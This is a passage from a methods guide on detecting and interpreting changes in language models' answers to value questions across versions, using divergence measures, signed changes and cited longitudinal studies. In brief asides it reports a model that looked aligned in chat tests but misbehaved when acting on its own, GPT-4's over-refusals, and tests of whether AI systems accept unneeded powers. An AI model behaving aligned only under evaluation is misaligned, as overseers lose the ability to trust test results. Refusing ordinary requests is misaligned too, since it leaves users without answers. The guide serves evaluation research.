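| TV | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| W1 (steps on the scale) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Square root of JS | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| JS (bits) | 0.006 | 0.062 |
| KL from older to newer version (bits) | 0.026 | 0.24 |

TV, W1 and the square root of JS satisfy the triangle inequality, so the total change can't exceed the sum of the steps. JS and KL don't satisfy it, and here the total is about ten times the sum. Ten updates that each stay within a limit of 0.001 bits of JS can together produce a change of 0.062 bits. The KL penalty in PPO training keeps the same reference only within one training phase. If the next phase starts from the new version, the penalty then measures change from that version.

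### Using the triangle inequality

The triangle inequality lets a tester set limits on the TV between two checkpoints without comparing them directly. If their TVs from the reference are 0.15 and 0.20, the TV between them must be at least 0.05 and at most 0.35. The same limits apply to a mean TV over many questions, provided all the comparisons use the same questions and weights.

That range is wide, which is the main weakness of a fixed reference. If version B were replaced with its mirror image C, the TV from A would stay at 0.20, even though the TV between B and C is 0.40. Also comparing each version with the previous one reveals this change and requires no new replies.

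Path length is much less useful in practice because every step adds sampling noise. With 50 replies per checkpoint, the TV between consecutive samples from an unchanged model with A's answers is about 0.13. After ten steps, the path length is about 1.3, while the TV between the first and last samples is still about 0.13. A tester who reports a path length should report the same sum for null comparisons.

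If a fixed reference sample happens to contain too few "always" replies, every later checkpoint will look more permissive than it is. The tester can reduce this error by collecting a larger reference sample once. With 500 reference replies and 50 from each later checkpoint, the chance level of TV falls from 0.13 to about 0.10. For a hosted model, the tester has to collect these replies before the provider withdraws the version.

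Developers with many checkpoints may also want to know when a change happened. Bhatia and colleagues measure *drift time*, the fraction of training completed before a stance's share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Their batch size and data imply about 6,000 training steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 500, so most of the change had happened by around the first saved checkpoint. Studying how it unfolded would require more checkpoints early in training. Drift time also depends on sample size, because smaller samples give wider confidence intervals, which the stance's share enters sooner.

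### Thirty days of chatbot judgments

Vasilyev's 30-day study shows how these choices affect real data. Twice a day from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Both runs on a given day used the same item order, which changed from day to day.

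The table gives the average difference between two scores for the same presidential action, ignoring the sign.

| Comparison | Claude and Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Added when the runs are one day apart | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Added between 1 and 25 days apart | 0.06 to 0.14 | About 0.3 |

These are differences between single scores, so even an unchanged chatbot gives a positive figure, and the same-day difference serves as the noise floor. Vasilyev attributes the jump after one day mostly to the new order of the items. One more day of news can hardly affect the judgment of actions taken months or years earlier, and the jump appeared in every chatbot. This is persuasive, but order and date always changed together, so the study can't fully separate their effects. A third run on the same day with a different order would have done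 so.

If the noise floor is the same-day difference, the effect of item order counts as a change in the chatbot. Using the next-day difference instead leaves only the slow growth, which is small for Claude and Gemini. After 25 days, their scores for presidential actions differed from their own earlier scores by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points between chatbots from different providers on the same day.

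Most of the growth in Mistral's difference comes from one change on day 15. Only 1 in 29 pairs of days that are one day apart span the change, compared with 7 in 23 pairs a week apart and all pairs at least 16 days apart. A chart of average differences by number of days apart therefore makes this sudden change look like steady growth. Plotting the daily averages shows the jump on day 15, as well as two temporary changes in other chatbots.

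| Chatbot | Days affected | Main changes | Visible if comparing day 1 with day 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 to 9, 11 and 12 | Comments 16% longer; average reform score 3.41 instead of 3.67 | No |
| Mistral | 15 to 30 | Average size of action scores down from 3.20 to 2.50; confidence down from 4.05 to 2.92 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 | Zero scores up to 8% or 14% of actions, depending on effort setting, from 2.5% or less | No |

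Vasilyev concludes that the provider probably served a different model or configuration under the Sonnet name on the six affected days. On those days, the chatbot gave August 2026 as the end of its training knowledge, instead of its usual January 2026. On day 10, it answered "January" again and its comments returned to their normal length. Sonnet's scores for presidential actions barely changed, so a tester who asked only about those would have missed the difference.

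Opus 5 gave no such sign of its shift towards neutral answers, which affected the scores of all four administrations. Its confidence fell by about half a point, and comments with words such as "uncertain" became about twice as common. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which suggests a link, but the cause is unknown. Both effort settings changed together, which suggests a shared cause.

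Vasilyev had found the five unusual days by looking at the data, so testing those days for significance would have been biased. He instead compared all the days before the release with the release day and all the days after it. Although this put four ordinary days in the first group, 11 of the 12 quantities still differed significantly.

It also helped that he plotted the average size of the scores, ignoring their signs. The average signed score for the 40 actions stayed near zero for every chatbot because positive and negative scores cancelled out, so a move towards neutral answers would barely affect it.

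Combining replies from many days can also hide short episodes. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5 gave zero scores to 14.3% of the actions on the unusual days, but the average for the whole month was only about 3%. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) recommends comparing extended periods, partly because they provide enough data for reliable estimates, and notes that periods of different lengths can reveal different things. Testers should collect a few replies every day, then compare both individual days and longer periods.

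### Twelve generations of open models

Over longer periods, changes between successive releases can be much larger. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It used five tests of truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and unnecessary refusals, with 200 items per test and three prompt templates. Four of the five tests were not the standard versions, so the scores are weak evidence of how trustworthy each model is, but the study used the same items throughout.

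Scores changed between generations by an average of 8.00 percentage points in either direction. Chance alone would produce 2.22 points, by the audit's estimate. Nearly half of the changes (47.5%) were for the worse, so newer releases weren't reliably better. The average change was still 7.68 points when both generations had the same number of parameters, so model size can't be the only cause.

The Qwen models' scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, rose from 40.7 in the first generation to 65.0 in the second, then fell to 43.0 in the third. Comparing only the first and third generations shows a rise of 2.3 points, although the two steps between them were +24.3 and −22.0. Across all families and tests, the two steps added up to 16.0 points on average, ignoring their signs, while the first and last generations differed by 10.8. Noise accounts for part of the gap between those two averages, but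 not for swings as large as Qwen's.

Leaving out one test at a time gave averages from 6.36 to 8.89 points, all well above the chance level. The audit's intervals are probably too narrow, because both steps in each family use the same middle generation. If that generation scored unusually high by chance, the first step would look too positive and the second too negative.

*The Moving Target* recommends testing again after any change to the weights, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the chat template, the model's size or the instruction training. This is sensible for value questions too, although the audit covered only fairly small open models and measured scores, not answer distributions. A score combines many answers, so it can stay the same while many of them change in opposite directions. Nobody can now work out how many answers changed in the audit, because it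 stored only the totals for each test instead of every reply labelled by question and version.

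## Finding the direction of a change and judging whether it matters

A divergence measures how much a model's answers changed, but not in which direction. The tester can find the direction by subtracting the old version's share for each answer from the new version's. Whether the change matters depends on what caused it and on which answers the tester considers worse.

### Why a divergence has no direction

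KL, JS and TV each add up one term per answer, so relabeling the answers in the same way for both versions doesn't change the total. W1 depends on the order of the answers, but reversing the whole scale doesn't change it, because the same amounts of probability cross the same gaps in the opposite direction.

This is enough to prove that none of the four measures can show direction:

1. Reversing version A's distribution (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10) gives the same distribution again.
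2. Reversing version B's distribution (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30) gives version C's (0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10).
3. Reversing both distributions in a comparison doesn't change the measure, so the distance from A to B must equal the distance from A to C.

B is more permissive towards employers than A, and C is stricter. The same proof applies to any other measure that treats the two ends of the scale alike, so another formula of this kind wouldn't help.

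KL is the same for B and C whichever version comes first, so its asymmetry doesn't help find the direction of the change. The order of the versions affects how much weight KL gives to lost and new answers, but KL doesn't depend on which end of the scale those answers are on.

The TV and the old version's answer distribution are sometimes enough to determine the direction of a change. If the old version answered "yes" 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the TV is 0.20, the share of "yes" must have fallen to 70%, because it can't rise to 110%. A tester who also has the new version's distribution doesn't need this inference and can just subtract one distribution from the other.

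### Opposite changes in real training runs

Bhatia and colleagues' results include a real case of two changes similar in size but opposite in direction. They studied *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. They compared PPO and SimPO with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from the pairs without a separate model to score replies. The table shows how the share of each stance changed after training on UltraFeedback, a public set of such pairs. The last two columns are calculated from the published changes.

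| Topic and method | Support | Neutral | Oppose | TV | Change in support minus change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 | +0.11 |
| Immigration, DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.18 | +0.19 |
| Abortion, DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 | 0.13 | +0.01 |

On immigration, PPO and DPO changed the answers by almost the same amount, but the model supported immigration more often after PPO and opposed it more often after DPO. With 250 replies per topic, chance alone would produce a total variation distance (TV) of at most about 0.05, and both TVs are about twice that. On abortion, DPO led to a slightly larger TV, but support and opposition rose almost equally, so the model took sides more often without favouring either one.

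Bhatia and colleagues consider the changes from preference training small. Their main finding is that a model's values come mostly from the preceding stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two sets of examples. In WildChat, 72.3% of the relevant examples they sampled were neutral, while in Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, 67% were supportive. The models picked up these tendencies. The small Llama model's neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38 with WildChat but only 0.01 with Alpaca, which raised its support by 0.15. The developers of both data sets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

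Standard preference data may have little effect because the preferred and rejected replies usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supporting and an opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained on these pairs twice, once preferring the supporting replies and once the opposing ones. On immigration, DPO strongly increased support in the first case but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition in the second. PPO changed support by 0.00 in the first case and −0.02 in the second, although a weaker KL penalty allowed larger changes.

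Testers should therefore look for changed values especially after a developer changes the fine-tuning examples or uses preference pairs whose answers express different opinions. The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, but Bhatia and colleagues mention later work that found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

### Sharper answers

Version E no longer gives the extreme answers that version A gave, but its mean answer is still 2.5 on the scale from 1 to 4. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean, fell from 0.81 to 0.50. An unchanged mean with a smaller standard deviation shows that the model's answers have become more uniform without becoming stricter or more permissive on average.

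*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with people who had answered the World Values Survey, and separated differences in position from differences in spread. It used W2, which is like W1 but uses squared distances. For bell-shaped distributions on a single scale, the square of W2 equals the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The paper used a version of this formula for ten values at once and found that differences in means accounted for about 92% of the squared distance.

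The 92% figure makes the difference in spread look less important than it was. Of the 21 models described in detail, 11 had less varied answers than any national group in the survey. Squaring the two differences shrinks the smaller one relative to the larger one. On a single scale, a mean that moves by 1 point and a standard deviation that falls by 0.3 would also give 92%. Reporting both changes in points on the scale is clearer.

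Sharper answers can also produce a signed change. Suppose the old version says "yes" 60% of the time, and an update makes the model more decisive, as halving the temperature would. The share of "yes" then rises to 69%, because "yes" was already the more common answer. A tester who has the letter probabilities can check whether a single change in temperature would turn the old version's answers into the new version's on most questions. If so, greater decisiveness is the simplest explanation.

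The change may still matter to users. One in ten replies from version A included the view that employers should never read staff e-mail, but none from version E did. With millions of users, that would remove a common human view from many conversations.

### More hedging

To recognise hedging, the tester needs a separate category for it and should then look at the replies that still take a side. Suppose the old version supports a policy in 40% of replies, hedges in 20% and opposes it in 40%. In one possible successor these shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, and in another they are 20%, 40% and 40%. Both successors hedge twice as often as the old version, and both have a TV of 0.20 from it. Among replies that take a side, support is still 50% in the first successor but has fallen to 33% in the second, where all the new hedging replaced support.

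Hedging can also look like a political shift. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. The size of the drift varied by topic and model. The models also hedged more over time.

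These two findings may partly describe the same change. As Vasilyev notes, studies typically find that language models lean left of centre. If such a model hedges more, its average position moves towards the centre, and therefore to the right, even if it never expresses a right-wing view. On Claude Opus 5's unusually neutral days, scores similarly moved towards zero from both sides. To separate a political shift from hedging, a tester would need to average the positions of only those replies that take a side.

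More hedging may be an improvement on a question that divides the public, but it is harder to defend on one that almost everyone answers the same way, such as whether slavery was wrong. At the extreme, users no longer get an answer, as with GPT-4's refusals in 2023.

### New facts behind a judgement

A model may change its answer because it has learned something new. Suppose a country passes a law requiring employers to get a court order before reading staff e-mail, and only the new version's training data includes the law. The new version might then answer "rarely" more often, even though it weighs privacy against employers' interests the same way as before.

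The tester can check this most directly by asking both versions again with the law stated in the question. If their answers now agree, the new fact probably explains the difference. If they still differ, something else has changed too. The tester should also check that the fact is correct. Even if it is, the change may matter, because a model whose answers about what is right change whenever the law does may be treating "legal" and "right" as the same thing.

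Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, designed their survey with this problem in mind. They wrote 573 questions, put them in 22 forms each, and asked 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. The questions fell into three groups:

- questions whose answers could change with the news, such as which candidate voters trust most on an issue;
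- questions about the election whose answers should stay the same, such as what the debate on healthcare was like before 2024;
- 32 questions unrelated to the election, taken from tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge.

Which answers change is a clue to the cause, but not a reliable one. If a model's answers change only on questions about current events, new information is a likely cause. If its answers to stable questions change too, the model itself has probably changed. But around 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed on questions about current events and apparently not on the stable election questions, even when it had no internet access and couldn't have looked up the news.

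### Signed changes and the mean answer

The simplest figures to report beside a divergence are the signed changes in each answer's share. For ordered answers, the tester can add the changes in the mean and standard deviation. The table gives all of these for the four successors to version A.

| Compared with A | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Always | W1 | Change in mean | Change in standard deviation |
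|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.14 |
| C | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.14 |
| D | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.03 |
| E | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.31 |

W1 is never smaller than the size of the change in the mean, because W1 is the sum of the absolute values of the cumulative differences and the change in the mean is their signed sum. For B, no two differences have opposite signs, so both sums are 0.40. For E, the differences are 0.10, 0 and −0.10, so W1 is 0.20 but the mean does not change.

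W1 equals the size of the change in the mean when all the movement goes one way along the scale, and exceeds it by more as more of the movement cancels out. In Bhatia and colleagues' immigration results, DPO led to a W1 of 0.12 but a change in the mean of −0.08, if "oppose", "neutral" and "support" count as −1, 0 and +1. Most of the movement was towards opposition, but a little went towards support.

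Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, combined a divergence with a signed measure. They asked three models to imitate respondents to an American election survey, and reworded the questions to try to reduce the models' tendency to give socially desirable answers. JS measured the distance between the models' answers and the real respondents' answers, and a signed *desirability gap* measured how far the models leaned towards the socially desirable option. They counted a rewording as reducing bias on a question only if the models had originally leaned that way and both measures fell.

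This rule guards against two mistakes. JS can fall for reasons unrelated to the bias, and the desirability gap can fall while the overall match with people gets worse. In one test, when the question asked what "this respondent" would think, both measures fell reliably for Llama-3.1-8B, but only the desirability gap fell reliably for GPT-4.1-mini.

A signed measure also depends on how the tester labels the two ends of the scale. Chapala and colleagues could identify a socially desirable answer for nine of their ten questions from the 2020 survey, and in all nine it was also the more left-leaning answer. The same fall in the gap could therefore be read as a reduction in bias or a shift to the right. To help readers judge this, they measured how strongly each question divided left and right. Questions on drug addiction and gender roles did so only weakly.

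### Distances to two reference groups

If a group's answers match version A's, the distance to that group can't distinguish B from C, but distances to two groups with different views can. Suppose a survey finds that staff answer the e-mail question with shares of 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 and 0, while managers answer with 0, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. The table gives the W1 from each version to each group.

| Version | Distance to staff | Distance to managers |
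|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.70 |

B has moved towards the managers and C towards the staff. E is as far from each group as A was, so these distances can't replace the direct comparison between versions. They are also of little use on questions where the two groups agree. Readers of the report need the groups' names and the survey date, since people's opinions change too.

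Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, used the survey answers of Democrats and Republicans in this role. They trained two copies of each model on simulated user feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from an audience of 90% Republicans. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, and computed two figures:

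- *choice divergence*, the share of questions on which the copies chose different answers;
- the *directional political gap*, which is positive if the copy trained mostly by Democrats chose answers with more support among Democrats, relative to Republicans, than the other copy did.

Choice divergence averaged 40.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. The directional gap was positive in all five training runs of every model. If the feedback had no effect on direction, the chance of a given model having five positive gaps would be 1 in 32.

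Choice divergence and the directional gap supported different conclusions when the researchers left one political area out of the training and tested the copies on it. Qwen's copies differed in the expected direction in every run. GPT-OSS's copies also gave different answers, but the direction varied with the topic and the question format. The directional gap is therefore much stronger evidence for Qwen than for GPT-OSS that the copies extended their party's views to a new subject. Choice divergence alone would have suggested that both models' copies had done so.

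### A control version

The developer can train a *control version* in the same way on neutral data to help separate the effect of the content from the effect of training itself. Besides the copy trained on correct medical advice, Kaplan made a matched pair from risky and prudent financial advice to check whether the results depended on the subject.

The tester should compare the updated version with the control directly. The difference between their distances from the original can be misleading. Suppose neutral training turns version A into the control, C, and the real update turns A into B. B and C each have a TV of 0.20 from A, so the difference is zero, which suggests that the update's content had no effect. But the TV between B and C is 0.40. Subtracting signed changes avoids this problem. The share of "always" rose by 0.20 in B and stayed the same in C, so the update's content accounts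 for a rise of 0.20.

Chance differences in training can also separate two versions. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment has no pair of copies trained on the same feedback, so part of their choice divergence may be random. Randomness is unlikely to explain the direction, which was the same in every run. In a side experiment with a smaller Qwen model, both copies learned from feedback that represented the whole population. The copies disagreed on 3.8% of the questions, compared with 31.9% when each copy had its own audience. This suggests that randomness is a minor factor, but each figure comes from a single run.

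Outsiders can't train a control version of a hosted model, but they can partly make up for this by including questions unrelated to values, as Cen and colleagues did with mathematics and medicine. If the answers to those questions change as much as the answers to value questions, the update probably had a broad effect on how the model replies.

### Deciding which changes are worse

Even when the direction of a change is known, people can disagree about whether it is an improvement. A staff union would probably think version B worse than A, while an employers' association might think it better. The tester needs to state which answers would be worse, and why, before seeing the results.

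Kaplan labelled one answer to each question as aligned and kept only questions on which, in Kaplan's view, no reasonable reviewer would dispute the label. That rule suits questions about whether an AI system should accept powers its task doesn't need. It would exclude most value questions in this kind of survey, because reasonable people disagree about topics such as immigration and staff e-mail. For those questions, the tester can use one of the developer's published policies as the standard, such as a commitment to neutrality on party politics, or report the distances to several groups and let readers judge.

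The same statement should cover how to score hedging. In Kaplan's scheme, only declining unneeded powers counts as aligned, so a model that moves from declining to hedging gets a lower score. Under a policy of political neutrality, a similar move could count as an improvement. The statement should also set a tolerance limit, since a change for the worse may be too small to act on.

### Can direction-blind measures catch the unexpected?

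TV and JS respond to changes nobody thought to look for, which is the best argument for using them. A signed summary covers only the direction someone defined in advance. For example, the change in the mean misses version E entirely, and a left–right score would not show that a model had become much more religious without changing its party politics.

This is a good argument against relying on a mean or a party score, but not against the full list of signed changes. Whenever TV is above zero, the list shows which answers changed, and like TV, it requires no prediction. TV's advantage over the list is that it reduces each question to one number, so a tester with 500 questions can sort them and start reading where the answers changed most.

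A direction-blind measure also can't detect a change that the questions don't bring out. Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. The model then gave different answers to Democrats and Republicans on 19% to 24% of the test questions. A survey that never mentions the user's party would miss this behaviour, whichever measure the tester used. Kaplan cites a similar case in which additional safety training made a model look aligned in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

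The study by Cen and colleagues is a practical test of the argument because they looked for changes of any kind. They turned each reply into an embedding and measured its distance from the average embedding of the same model's replies to the same question over the whole period. They found abrupt, lasting changes on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last change appeared only in GPT-4o's results and matches a known update to that model. The researchers had not predicted the other two and could not explain them.

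The change on 3 September probably did not involve any values. Cen and colleagues print two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies to a question about how men and women would vote. Both decline to give percentages, and the main difference is that the later one opens with an apology. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed even though the researchers had requested a fixed version, and several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI changed on the same date. The researchers also started using a different Perplexity model that day, so a change in their own software is a plausible cause. The measure detected a real difference, but judging whether it mattered required reading the replies.

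The method could also miss a large change. Suppose a model gives one reply every day in the first half of the period and a very different one every day in the second half. The average lies midway between the two replies, so both are about equally far from it, just as B and C are equally far from A, and the chart stays flat. Comparing each day with the first day, as well as with the average, would reveal the change.

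Direction-blind measures are therefore useful for choosing which questions to examine, provided the tester keeps the original replies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, argues for asking models about a wide range of topics every day or week, because researchers usually can't find out later how a model used to answer. A tester who has stored the replies can define a new category or signed measure years later and apply it to every earlier version.
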